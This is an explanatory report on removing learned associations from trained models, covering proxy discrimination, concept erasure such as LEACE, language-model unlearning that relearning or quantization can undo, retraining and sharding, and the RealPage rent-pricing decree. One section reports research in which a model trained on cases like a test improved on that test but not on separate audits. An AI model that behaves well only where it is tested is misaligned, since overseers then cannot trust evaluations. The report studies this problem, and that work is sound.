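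Regulators can also ask why a variable predicts the outcome. In 2019 New York's Department of Financial Services warned life insurers about using outside data with no demonstrable causal link to mortality. Prince and Schwarcz support a similar rule but would accept a plausible causal explanation in place of proof. Stained teeth in an applicant's photograph would qualify because they suggest smoking, but nobody could offer such an explanation for hairstyle. Since some models use as many as 70,000 variables, Prince and Schwarcz would ask for explanations of only the most important ones.

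Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, define a proxy differently, as any part of a model that correlates closely with the protected characteristic and influences the result. By that definition, poverty could be a proxy for race in a city where the two are closely correlated, even if it predicts reoffending for reasons unrelated to race. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* suggests that lawmakers could gradually develop limits on how much "proxy power" a variable may have. *The Proxy Problem* (Sloan and Warner, 2019) raises the broader concern that proxies unfairly let one part of a person's life have serious consequences in another that seems unrelated. That concern applies to poverty as well as to the street.

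No statistical test can settle this disagreement. The test that Prince and Schwarcz propose can show that poverty predicts reoffending among people of the same race, but not whether a parole board should count poverty against anyone. An order that forbids "race and its proxies" leaves the company to guess which definition of "proxy" the judge meant.

### When ignoring a factor harms the group it describes

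An order to ignore a factor may not work, but Lemley and Casey describe a case in which it would cause harm by working. Courts in the United States use risk scores to help decide whether to release people before trial. Men are much more likely than women to reoffend, and a judge who found sex among the inputs would probably order its removal. But a score that ignores sex overstates women's risk. Lemley and Casey cite a 2018 study by Matthew DeMichele and colleagues, which examined a pretrial risk score called the Public Safety Assessment in Kentucky. Lemley and Casey argue that where people really do differ, "insisting on treating them alike can itself be a form of discrimination".

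Suppose that, among defendants with a certain criminal record, 30% of the men and 15% of the women would be arrested again before trial, and that three quarters of these defendants are men. If sex is not an input to the model and cannot be inferred from the other inputs, the model gives all of them the average risk, about 26%. This overstates the women's risk by 11 points and understates the men's by 4. A judge who releases people with a risk below 20% would have released the women under the old score, which used sex, but will now detain them.

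Here a good proxy would help the women by restoring part of the difference, but Pope and Sydnor's method would not, because it also gives everyone the same value for sex.

The same arithmetic applies to any group whose average differs, including a racial group, so it cannot by itself justify keeping a factor. If the lender in the loan example caused some of the past defaults by charging Black borrowers more, keeping race in its model would make the predictions more accurate for as long as the old pattern lasted, but it would also penalize Black applicants for the lender's earlier conduct.

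## Can a learned association be cut out of a trained model?

A company ordered to remove a learned association has usually finished training its model and would like to keep it. It could try to change some of the model's parameters, or some of the intermediate values it computes, so that the association disappears and everything else still works. To do this, engineers need to know where in the model the association is located.

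### Why no single parameter holds the association

Suppose the lender replaces its short formula with a neural network that takes 50 items of information about each applicant. The network has 1,000 units, called neurons, each of which calculates a weighted sum of all 50 items and replaces any negative result with zero. A last set of weights combines the neurons' results into a score. This network has 51,000 weights, and its 30-point penalty for Black applicants might now be the sum of 1,000 contributions that average 0.03 points each.

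The association spreads across the network because training adjusts every weight at every step, and nothing favours storing a pattern in one place. Switching off one neuron would barely change the penalty, and switching off all the neurons involved would destroy the model, because the network also uses their weights to assess income and debts.

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, argue that there is no clean way to find and delete a specific piece of information in a model's parameters. They distinguish removal, which takes chosen records out of the training data, from suppression, which keeps certain content out of the outputs. Neither suits a pattern learned across thousands of records.

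### Erasing a factor from a representation

Concept erasure works on a representation, the list of numbers, often 768 or more, that a model calculates at an intermediate stage. An eraser changes this list before the rest of the model uses it, which avoids the search through the parameters.

The best-known eraser is LEACE ("least-squares concept erasure"). Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear predictor can recover a factor from a representation if and only if every number in the representation has zero covariance with the factor. A linear predictor is a weighted sum, like the lender's original formula, and it cannot recover the factor if it does no better than giving the same guess for everyone. With two groups, zero covariance means that both groups have the same average representation.

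The proof starts from the fact that a linear predictor's average output for a group equals its output for the group's average representation. If two groups have the same average representation, the predictor's average output is therefore the same for both. Under any convex penalty for errors, such as squared error, a constant guess then does at least as well as the predictor, because varying the output around its average can only raise the expected penalty or leave it unchanged. Conversely, if the average representations differ, some linear predictor can use the difference.

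The eraser is:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here x is the representation and μ is its average. W rescales the representation so that its numbers are uncorrelated and vary equally. P picks out the part of the rescaled representation that covaries with the factor. W⁺ undoes the rescaling, and the formula subtracts the result from x. Of all linear edits that bring the covariance to zero, this one changes the representation least, measured by the average squared change.

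For example, suppose a representation has only two numbers, which are uncorrelated and each have average 0 and variance 1, so W changes nothing. Half the applicants are in group A and average (0.3, 0.4), and the other half average (−0.3, −0.4). The direction that separates the two averages is (0.6, 0.8). An applicant at (1, 2) lies 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2 units along it. LEACE subtracts 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.32, 1.76), which leaves (−0.32, 0.24). Repeating this calculation for every applicant moves both group averages to (0, 0).

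The lender would need to know some borrowers' race to calculate P, but not to apply the eraser to new applicants. In a network with many layers, the lender could apply LEACE at each one, which Belrose and colleagues call "concept scrubbing". They suggest linear methods may be enough for large networks, because research has found that networks often encode features as directions of this kind.

### Four points that defeat a linear eraser

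LEACE can leave group membership recoverable by a nonlinear calculation. For example, one group might be split evenly between the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and another between (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so the coordinates have zero covariance with group membership and LEACE changes nothing. But multiplying the two coordinates still identifies the group, because the product is 1 for every member of the first group and −1 for every member of the second.

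A neural network can find this pattern easily. The absolute value of the coordinates' sum is 2 for the first group and 0 for the second, and two neurons can compute it. So a later part of the model could still use the factor even after a linear eraser has worked exactly as proven.

Researchers ran into this problem in practice before LEACE existed. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues reduced gender bias in word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words, by finding a "gender direction" and subtracting it. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that words with male associations still clustered together afterwards, as did words with female associations, and that a classifier could still tell the two groups apart.

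He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, measured how much information remains after LEACE is applied. They tested it on four image models and 85 pairs of attributes in a collection of face photographs. A linear predictor trained and tested on the same data used to fit the eraser scored an AUC of exactly 0.5, equivalent to guessing, as the theorem guarantees. On new photographs, linear predictors reached about 0.54 to 0.55, and small neural networks reached between 0.86 and 0.90. This is strong evidence against linear erasure being enough, though it doesn't show that any model would use the remaining information.

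### When erasure distorts the scores

Linear erasure can also remove too much. After LEACE, any linear score has the same average for both groups, even if they differ in the outcome the model predicts.

Suppose 30% of group A default on their loans, compared with 10% of everyone else. A useful score puts borrowers who will repay 50 points above those who will default. If the score has the same average in both groups among repayers, and likewise among defaulters, group A averages 10 points lower because a larger share of its members default. LEACE forces that gap to zero. The score can stay useful only if it makes up the 10 points elsewhere, for instance by adding 10 points for everyone in group A, which puts its repayers above other repayers and its defaulters above other defaulters. He et al. prove that, in general, when the factor and the outcome are associated, no linear score can predict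 the outcome, have equal averages across the groups, and treat people with the same outcome alike on average.

Adjusting the model internally resembles the lender's option of adding points afterwards, but it is harder to see. A judge who told the lender to stop marking people down for being Black might not have meant this kind of adjustment.

He and colleagues found a real case in 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. They wanted a representation that could be used to diagnose a collapsed lung without revealing whether the patient had a chest tube, which doctors often insert to treat one. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung. Erasing information about the tube with LEACE cut the AUC of a linear classifier for collapsed lung from 0.91 to 0.73. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a predictor could still detect the tube after erasure, with an AUC of 0.77,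 down from 0.87.

They then erased the differences separately within each diagnosis. The linear diagnosis recovered to 0.87, and the tube was about as detectable as before. This version did much less damage, but it deliberately kept whatever could be inferred about the tube from the diagnosis. The lender's equivalent would be to let the score reflect different default rates while removing other linear traces of race. Whether that satisfies an order is a legal question that engineers would need answered before choosing an eraser.

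### Can nonlinear erasure finish the job?

Nonlinear erasers are designed to remove every pattern that could reveal the factor, including patterns like the four points. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti tested earlier erasers on texts labelled by the writer's or subject's gender or race (*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, 2026). Even after the best of these erasers was applied, nonlinear predictors could still identify the label 8 to 14 percentage points more accurately than chance.

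Akbari and colleagues' own method, Obliviator, reshapes the representation in stages to reduce its measured dependence on the factor being erased, including nonlinear dependence. Afterwards, predictors of that factor did about as well as chance, though this was shown only for the predictors that the team tried. Erasure also lowered accuracy on the model's actual task, such as identifying someone's profession from a biography. The loss was smaller when the eraser could use data labelled with the correct professions. With those labels and representations from a more capable language model, full erasure lowered accuracy only slightly. A skewed sample made the trade-off worse. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the loss partly reflects how a particular model has mixed the factor with other information, so it need not be a fixed fact about the world.

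*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) trains an encoder to produce an erased representation, and a decoder to rebuild the original from that representation plus the factor to be removed. The paper proves that if the decoder rebuilds everything perfectly and the erased representation is statistically independent of the factor, then the erased representation loses all information about the factor and keeps all other information. Real training only approximates these two conditions, so the proof does not certify any particular trained eraser.

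The proof also assumes that the other information is independent of the factor. If it is not, as with income and race in the loan data, no eraser can remove all of the factor and keep all of the other information. In a simulation, Simai and colleagues found that small departures from independence did only a little harm.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives a ceiling on what can survive. If Z is the erased version of representation X, and A is the factor, then perfect erasure requires:

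information that Z keeps about X ≤ H(X | A)

H(X | A) is the uncertainty that remains about X once someone knows A. If a representation holds 10 bits of information and fully reveals which of two equally large groups a person belongs to, knowing the group removes one bit, so at most nine can remain once the group information is erased. The lender's predictions might have depended on the lost bit. For some data, it is also impossible to keep as much information as H(X | A) allows.

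### How language models "forget"

With language models, engineers usually change the parameters themselves by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, survey the main techniques:

- **Gradient ascent** reverses ordinary training. Instead of making the words in a chosen set of texts more probable, it makes them less probable. It has no natural stopping point, and the model can end up producing nonsense. Engineers therefore often add a penalty for getting worse on a "retain set" of texts that the model should still handle well.
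- **Negative preference optimization (NPO)** also lowers the probability of the chosen texts, but it compares this probability with the original one and eases off as it falls. At the usual formula's simplest setting (β = 1), the push drops to about 2% of its initial strength once a text is 100 times less probable than before.
- **Representation misdirection (RMU)** trains the model to produce random internal signals when it meets the forbidden topic.
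- **Refusal training** teaches the model to answer "I don't know".

Gradient ascent and NPO are designed to remove knowledge, while the other two techniques are designed only to suppress it. But Ren and colleagues review growing evidence that removal methods often act like suppression methods. All four also need examples to work on, and no list of sentences covers everything a model has learned about race.

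### Forgotten answers come back

If a method only suppresses knowledge, later training on harmless data may restore it. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, using a language model that had learned facts about 200 invented authors. They made the model forget ten of the authors, including their names. They then trained some versions on other questions about those ten, such as where they were born, and other versions on questions asking for the names of different authors.

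The questions about different authors brought back far more of the forgotten names than questions about the forgotten authors themselves, apparently because they had the same sentence structure as the forgotten questions. In one comparison, they restored names after a few steps of training, while questions about the forgotten authors restored none. In another experiment, on Harry Potter trivia, "lorem ipsum" filler text revived forgotten answers about as well as passages about Harry Potter did. Rewording the questions to be forgotten in many ways before unlearning made the forgetting last better.

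Companies often continue training a model after release, which could unintentionally undo a repair that had satisfied a court. In *Not All Change Is Damage*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) measured how large this effect can be. They made a small Llama model forget facts about real people, then trained it on 1,000 ordinary instructions unrelated to those facts. In a separate test, they retrained it on a tenth of the forgotten facts and checked whether the others came back. The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions the model answered correctly. For the two recovery tests, it shows the highest score across several training settings.

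| Method | Forgotten facts, right after unlearning | After ordinary training | After retraining on a tenth | Facts it should have kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92 | – | – | 89 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain set | 0 | 33 | 48 | 81 |
| RMU | 0 | 14 | 53 | 78 |
| KLUE, which targets particular neurons | 0 | 28 | 57 | 82 |
| NPO | 0 | 8 | 8 | 56 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain set, plus UMU | 0 | 10 | 11 | 88 |

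A model with no information about these people would still answer some questions correctly by chance. A score of zero therefore suggests that unlearning pushed the model away from the correct answers rather than removing them. Part of the rise after ordinary training may also be a return to chance-level accuracy. The results after retraining on a tenth of the facts are harder to explain this way, because the test questions covered the other nine tenths.

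The forgotten facts were hard to recover after NPO, but the model lost more than a third of the knowledge it should have kept. Li and colleagues' own addition, UMU, repeatedly lets a copy of the model relearn the forgotten answers, then trains the main model to withhold them even after the same change to its weights. This reduced recovery but did not stop it. When combined with gradient ascent, UMU preserved nearly all of the knowledge the model should have kept, but slightly more of the forgotten facts came back than with NPO.

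The results also depend heavily on the test. In the tests on invented authors, ordinary training raised the scores for forgotten answers by only a few points. But when Li and colleagues took a model that had been unlearned with RMU and retrained it on a tenth of those answers, its score on the rest rose from 14 to 88. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports that knowledge unlearned with its method, JensUn++, did not return after harmless training in tests on three models. Forgotten knowledge therefore doesn't always return, but a company can't assume that its method prevents this.

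### Compression can undo the edit

Before releasing a language model, companies often compress it through quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer bits. A 4-bit version allows only 16 different values, so quantization rounds each parameter to the nearest one.

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that compressing a model by rounding its parameters can bring forgotten knowledge back. In one example, a model's knowledge of the forgotten material returned to about 89%. Unlearning methods change each parameter very little to avoid disturbing the rest of the model. If the old and new values round to the same number, compression undoes the edit. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) explains that 8-bit compression is often safer because its steps are about 16 times finer than those of 4-bit compression, so more of the small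 changes survive.

In *Forgetting That Sticks*, Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) measured how 4-bit compression affects unlearning in a model with 8 billion parameters. Unlearning typically changed a parameter by about a millionth, while the closest values in the 4-bit version were about 840 millionths apart. With methods based on gradient ascent, accuracy on the forgotten questions about dangerous biology rose again by roughly 5 to 7 percentage points after compression.

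Other methods survived compression mainly because they had little effect to begin with, lowering accuracy on the material they were meant to remove by an average of 1.6 points. When the team applied these methods more strongly, the model did forget, but its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell to between 20% and 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

Sadhu and colleagues propose concentrating the edit in about 3% of the model's parameters. Their method traces which layers contribute most to the forbidden answers and enlarges any edit that rounding would erase. Compression then lowered accuracy on the forgotten questions by a further 4 points, and the model's general-knowledge score fell by no more than 3 points.

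*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) describes another method whose effect largely survives 4-bit compression. On one measure of memorised text, the edited model scored 5.8 after compression, compared with 46.4 for the compressed original. A model retrained without the texts, the usual standard of comparison, scored 20.1. A copyright owner might be happy that the edited model showed less memorisation than one that had never seen the texts, but the low score suggests strong suppression rather than a faithful copy of what retraining would produce.

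### Training that fixes only the test

A company could also try to train a model out of bad behaviour by showing it examples of good behaviour, but the model may learn to behave well only in situations like the examples.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) tested this on older versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model. Training a model directly on cases resembling a test of fictional dilemmas improved its score on that test but not its results on separate audits. Less direct training generalised better. A model trained to advise people on ethical dilemmas almost stopped misbehaving on the test, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AI systems behaving well, also helped.

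Even so, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, was not optimistic later that year. Its *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that alignment training, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

None of this work concerned discrimination orders, but the same risk seems likely there. Suppose investigators find that a hiring chatbot rates otherwise identical CVs lower when they carry names common among Black Americans. The developer could train it on thousands of pairs of CVs until the ratings match. That training might not change how the chatbot rates a CV that mentions a historically Black college, or the tone of its interview questions. The results from Claude suggest using more varied training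 that also explains why race should not count, and then testing the chatbot on cases unlike those in its training.

### Would readable neurons allow precise edits?

Two findings from late 2026 challenge researchers' long-held view that individual neurons in a language model usually mix unrelated concepts. If neurons do mix them, switching one off to remove one association would damage others. Cammarata (2026), of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have a single main function, counting positive and negative signals separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

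These results make it more plausible that an engineer could find neurons that respond to, say, historically Black colleges and switch them off without badly damaging the model, which would be progress on the search problem. But even if most neurons have one main job, hundreds of them could each carry a small part of an association, including some of the remaining 10% and others for which it is only a minor job.

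Tests of targeted editing also give reasons for caution. KLUE concentrates its edits on neurons identified as linked to the forgotten facts, yet 28% of the answers in Li and colleagues' test were correct again after ordinary training. Sadhu and colleagues checked their choice of layers by also editing a random part of the model of the same size until it forgot equally well. They then measured how far each edit had disrupted the connections that originally produced the answers. The chosen layers scored 1.14 and the random part 0.74, so choosing the right place helped. But editing the random part also made the model stop answering, so a successful edit does not prove that engineers found where the knowledge was.

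Proxies would be a problem even if neurons were easier to interpret. In the Northside example, switching off a neuron that responded only to the neighbourhood would remove the effect of the large employer's closure along with the proxy for group A.

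## Does retraining remove what the model learned?

A company that cannot reliably edit a finished model can discard its parameters and train again, using only the data it is allowed to use. The excluded records cannot influence the new model, but it may still behave like the old one, depending on what the remaining records contain.

### Matching a model that never had the data

Exact unlearning must produce the same result as training without the chosen records, apart from chance differences between training runs. Retraining from scratch without those records does this automatically, and researchers often call it the "gold standard". Bogen and colleagues put that term in quotation marks because retraining can exclude only records that someone can find in the training data. They also avoid the term "exact unlearning" because people could take it to mean that a method can unlearn anything perfectly.

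Certified removal is a looser standard that lets a company adjust its existing model instead of retraining it. The company has to prove that every result is about as likely with the adjusted model as with a retrained one. The ε and δ in the definition of unlearning set the allowed difference. If ε is 0.1, δ is 0.001, and 40% of retrained models would refuse a particular loan applicant, then between 36% and 44% of adjusted models would refuse that applicant. Adjusted models will therefore still penalise Black applicants if retrained models do.

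Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, calculate how much the deleted records influenced the model's weights and adjust the weights to remove that influence. For most models the adjustment is slightly off, so they also add random noise during training to mask the error. The errors build up with each deletion, and eventually the company has to retrain the model. Their proof covers simple models such as logistic regression, but not a whole neural network. Bogen and colleagues add that researchers developed nearly all such methods for models that choose from a fixed set of answers, and that these methods do not carry over directly to models that generate text or images.

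### Subtracting a record from a linear regression

Linear regression allows exact unlearning without retraining. Suppose a lender predicts the loss on a loan as w × debt, with debt in tens of thousands of dollars and the loss in thousands. The weight that minimises squared error is:

w = sum of (debt × loss) ÷ sum of (debt²)

Three past borrowers had debts of 1, 2 and 3, and the lender lost 2, 3 and 10 on them. The debts multiplied by the losses add up to 38, and the squared debts add up to 14, so the weight w is 38 ÷ 14, or about 2.71. To delete the third borrower, the lender subtracts 3 × 10 = 30 from the first sum and 3² = 9 from the second. The new weight is 8 ÷ 5 = 1.6, exactly what the lender would get by recalculating from the other two borrowers.

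With several inputs, the weights are w = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, where X is a table with one row of inputs per borrower and y lists the outcomes. Deleting a borrower with inputs x gives:

new w = w − (XᵀX)⁻¹x × e ÷ (1 − h)

Here e is the old formula's error for that borrower, and h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x measures how unusual the borrower's inputs are. In the example, e is about 1.86 and h is 9 ÷ 14, or about 0.64, so the weight falls by 1.11, from 2.71 to 1.6.

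The lender's original scoring formula had five fitted numbers. If the lender had fitted the formula this way, it would need to keep only 20 running totals and could subtract all 2,000 copied records from them almost instantly.

The formula may also help explain why deletion works badly against a widespread pattern. If the old weights predicted a borrower's outcome perfectly, e is zero and deleting that borrower changes nothing. More generally, deleting the records that fit a pattern best weakens it least.

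### Training in shards

A neural network has no running totals to subtract from. Each training step starts from the weights that earlier steps produced, so a record that the program used early on affects everything afterwards. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning*, propose a way to contain that influence:

1. Divide the records into groups called shards, with each record in only one shard.
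2. Train a separate model on each shard.
3. Within a shard, add the records in slices, and save a copy of the model before adding each slice.
4. Let the models vote on every new case.

To delete a record, the company takes the one model trained on it, goes back to the copy saved before the record's slice was added, and retrains from there without the record. The other models were never trained on the record, so the result is exact.

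If the lender split its 10,000 records into ten shards, deleting one record would take at most a tenth of the work of full retraining. Slicing reduces the average work by up to another third. Slicing cannot save more because the late stages of training, which use nearly all of a shard's records, take the most computation and usually have to be repeated. In tests, Bourtoule and colleagues unlearned records 4.63 times faster than full retraining on a set of shopping records and 2.45 times faster on photographs of house numbers. On ImageNet, a much harder collection of photographs, the method was 1.36 times faster and slightly less accurate.

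Accuracy can fall because each model learns from fewer records. The company also has to store many saved copies, and it avoids less retraining as deletions increase. Ten random deletions would affect six or seven of the ten shards on average, and fifty would usually affect them all. If the 2,000 copied records were scattered at random, each shard would contain about 200 of them, and the lender would have to retrain all ten models.

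If the lender had instead kept the competitor's records in two shards of their own, it could drop the two models trained on those shards from the vote. Bourtoule and colleagues similarly suggest grouping the records that people are most likely to ask a company to delete. But a company has to group the records before training, and a court order usually comes afterwards.

Sharding does nothing about race. Every shard contains Black and white borrowers, so all ten models can learn the same association.

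### Why a factor has no records of its own

Suppose 10% of the lender's 8,000 white borrowers defaulted, compared with 20% of its 2,000 Black borrowers. The lender wants to delete records until race no longer predicts default. It could delete 222 of the 400 Black borrowers who defaulted, which brings their default rate down to 10%. Or it could delete 4,000 white borrowers who repaid, which brings the white rate up to 20%.

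Either deletion removes the association, but a model trained on the remaining records would predict a 10% risk for the average applicant in one case and 20% in the other. The lender would also be choosing records by their outcomes, so the remaining data would falsely show that the groups had repaid equally often. Deleting every Black borrower's record would not help either, because it would leave no evidence of how well the model's predictions fit Black applicants. The definition of exact unlearning applies equally well to all these deletions, so it provides no basis for choosing between them.

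A copied database does not raise this problem, because each record either came from the competitor or did not, regardless of what the model learned from it.

Image generators raise a problem similar to the one with race. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a company that removes every copyrighted image of Spiderman from an image generator's training data. The retrained generator might still produce a picture that resembles him, perhaps by combining a written description of the costume with what it learned from pictures of other masked heroes. This ability to generalise is also what makes such models useful.

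A copyright owner could therefore win a retraining order, see the company fully comply, and still find the character in the generator's output. If the owner's complaint is about the output, a filter might help more, although Bogen and colleagues expect filters to be imperfect too.

### What RealPage's software learned from landlords

The US Department of Justice has obtained a retraining order against RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. The department's amended complaint, *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), alleges that landlords gave RealPage confidential lease data and that RealPage used it to advise their competitors. RealPage estimated that it had at least 80% of the market for this kind of software.

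RealPage's main product, AI Revenue Management, used competitors' data in two ways. Three or four times a year, RealPage trained its models on data that included rental applications, records of visits by prospective tenants, and millions of signed leases. It then used the resulting parameters for clients across the country. Every night, the software applied those parameters to each building's own data to forecast vacancies and applications. It also used current, confidential data from nearby competitors to decide how far to move the rent.

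The department objected to the shared parameters as well as the shared data. Landlords who would once have reacted to market changes in their own ways now received recommendations from the same fitted parameters, which made their prices more predictable and more alike.

### Is the decree in force?

The Department of Justice filed the RealPage settlement on 24 November 2025 as a proposed final judgment, which the court could enter only after a public comment period. The department received eight comments and stood by the settlement's terms (Department of Justice, *United States et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al*, 2026). By 1 May 2026, the government had told the court that the settlement fully resolved its concerns (Perlman, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*, 2026).

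The judge approved the settlement later that month. Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* on 19 May that the judge had "signed off", and the Charlotte station WSOC-TV described a final judgment of nearly 40 pages. MLex's 18 May notice, *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026), is less clear, because the approval is "final" in its title but "preliminary" in its summary.

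The court probably entered the RealPage judgment on or about 18 May 2026, because the reports from May are better evidence than a July filing that seems to contradict them. That filing, the Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for Willow Bridge, a landlord company in the same case, lets the company use RealPage's software without a certificate "After entry by the Court of the RealPage Final Judgment", which sounds like a future event. But the same document defines the RealPage judgment as one "entered" in the case, and the condition would still make sense if the court had already entered it. The judgment would then run until May 2033, unless the department ends it early, which it may do after four years.

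The retraining deadline does not depend on that date. RealPage had 180 days from the entry of a separate order that bound it to the settlement's terms while the judge considered them. The department filed that order with the settlement, so the deadline cannot have been earlier than 23 May 2026.

The decree does not settle every claim against RealPage. North Carolina's attorney general told WSOC-TV that the state's case was continuing. RealPage has argued that the federal settlement makes the states' claims moot, and a group of states asked the court to reject that argument, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

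### Separate rules for running and training

The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) distinguishes "Runtime Operation", when RealPage's software recommends rents for a particular building, from "Model Training", when RealPage fits or adjusts the software's models.

At runtime, RealPage may not use nonpublic data from other owners' properties, with two exceptions. If a building has less than two years of its own records and its owner has no comparable building, RealPage may use data from another owner's building in a different metropolitan area. RealPage may also make limited use of market surveys from before 30 September 2024.

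This is probably the decree's most important restriction, because runtime is when the software matched a building's rents to its competitors' current ones. But it has a gap, because the decree's definition of other owners' data excludes anything a landlord types in itself. The American Antitrust Institute, a nonprofit that favours strong enforcement, warns in *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026) that a landlord could collect its competitors' plans and enter them. The institute believes RealPage could also train on such data, but the decree bars that without exception.

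The institute also finds the central definition ambiguous. On one reading, RealPage could keep using data from all its clients at runtime and would lose only data from landlords who do not use the pricing software. The institute thinks the stricter reading is right, and the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) supports it, saying that recommendations must be based on an owner's own nonpublic data or on public data.

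For training, the decree limits three things:

- **Age.** Competitors' nonpublic data must be at least 12 months old and must not come from active leases, meaning leases still in effect.
- **Rents.** Data on competitors' rents may train only one model, AI Supply II, which predicts whether a tenant will renew after the landlord has approved a rent offer. The other two models predict whether a prospective tenant will apply, and whether a current tenant will renew before there is an approved offer.
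- **Location.** These three models may identify geographic effects no finer than a state. Any other model trained on competitors' nonpublic data may identify only nationwide effects.

The department chose 12 months because it is the most common lease length, and only about 7% of leases run longer. To simplify checking, the decree treats a backup of lease records as free of active leases once it is 16 months old. A two-year lease signed 17 months ago could therefore enter the training data while the tenant is still paying the rent it records, but such cases should be rare.

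Because the age limit is rolling, the decree delays the use of competitors' data but does not ban it permanently. For example, RealPage cannot train on a one-year lease that began in June 2026 while the lease is in effect, but it can after the lease ends in June 2027.

The decree requires RealPage to retrain its models "so that data used to train all models is restricted" to permitted data. RealPage probably could not comply by training the old models further on permitted data, because they would still have been trained on the forbidden data. If so, the decree requires exact unlearning, though it doesn't use the term. The department's explanation is slightly less strict, saying that RealPage must retrain "should it be necessary".

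This retraining order was easy for RealPage to accept because the company already retrained its models several times a year, so the 180 days would normally have included at least one new version. RealPage also promised not to claim hardship later, and the decree provides for a monitor to check its use of data. The department did not ask for the models to be destroyed outright.

### The guardrails that engineers wrote

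The department blamed high rents partly on behaviour that RealPage's models had not learned. Engineers had written rules, called guardrails, that overrode the models' results. One prevented the software from recommending a rent below a range calculated from competitors' leases, although the software could still recommend rents above that range. When the software predicted that a landlord would miss its target for filling apartments, another rule, "revenue protection", lowered the target and then looked for the rents that would earn the most from fewer tenants.

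In June 2023 a landlord with many empty apartments complained that "something in your model is broken", because recommended rents were not falling much in the busy season. RealPage replied that leasing fewer apartments at higher rents would bring in more money. A RealPage data scientist explained elsewhere that a rule called revenue protection was blocking rent reductions the model would otherwise have recommended. Engineers could distinguish the rule's effect from the model's because the rule was written separately.

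The decree changes these rules directly:

| Old rule | What the decree requires |
|---|---|
| Recommendations could exceed the top of the competitors' range but not fall below the bottom | Landlords can allow recommendations to fall below the bottom by as much as they can exceed the top |
| Revenue protection lowered the target number of leases | No lowering of the target, except for rounding |
| Recommended rents rose when a type of apartment reached its target occupancy | The increase may use only the building's own information |
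| Software could limit increases and decreases differently | Equal limits in both directions, set by the landlord |

RealPage can make these changes by rewriting code, and an inspector can read the result. The guardrails are in that code and not in the models' parameters, so retraining the models would not have removed the guardrails, and deleting the guardrails would not have changed the parameters.

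### What could the retrained models still learn?

A model can still learn from old data how tenants respond to higher rents. Suppose that, across all landlords, each extra percentage point of rent increase in a renewal offer lowers the share of tenants who renew by two points. A landlord with 40 expiring leases a year could hardly discover this alone, because chance would typically move its renewal rate seven or eight points away from the true one. RealPage can estimate the effect from the combined records of many landlords. If tenants behave much as they did a year earlier, AI Supply II will learn nearly the same number from the permitted data as from the forbidden data.

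The age limit removes some useful information. A retrained model cannot learn from nonpublic data that competitors' apartments started emptying last month. But an estimate of how competitors' tenants respond to rent increases is still insight from competitors' nonpublic data, and the department's stated principle was that firms should not use such insight to set prices. The department decided that the age and location limits would keep the competitive risk small.

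The permitted data may also reflect the conduct that led to the case. If RealPage retrained in May 2026, its newest permitted data would date from May 2025, when its software could still use competitors' data and the old guardrails. If nearby rents were rising together, a tenant who received an 8% increase had less reason to leave than in a competitive market. A model trained on those renewals would underestimate how many tenants would leave if competitors started cutting rents, and the software could then recommend larger increases. This is only a possibility, and the size of the effect would depend on how much the old system had raised rents. Later retraining can include leases from after the change, but the decree does not require RealPage to drop the older ones.

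The limit on location may be easier to get around. The American Antitrust Institute points out that RealPage can combine old nonpublic data with recent, local public data, such as Zillow's monthly rent figures. Local vacancy rates or advertised rents can act as proxies for a city, so a model without a variable for Charlotte might still treat Charlotte differently. The decree bars models that "can identify geographic effects" finer than a state, and a judge could read that to include effects learned through proxies. But the department's explanation uses the term "geographic variables", which suggests it mainly meant labels such as a city or region.

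Even a state can be too small a unit, because the decree's definition of "States" includes the District of Columbia, where a "statewide" effect could describe a single city. The department had reasoned that states tend to be larger than local rental markets.

Making the data older and less local has a drawback. The institute cites a study by Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim, which found that where more landlords used pricing algorithms, rents fell faster when predicted demand was low. A model trained on old national or state data may detect a local slump later and so be slower to recommend a rent reduction that would help tenants.

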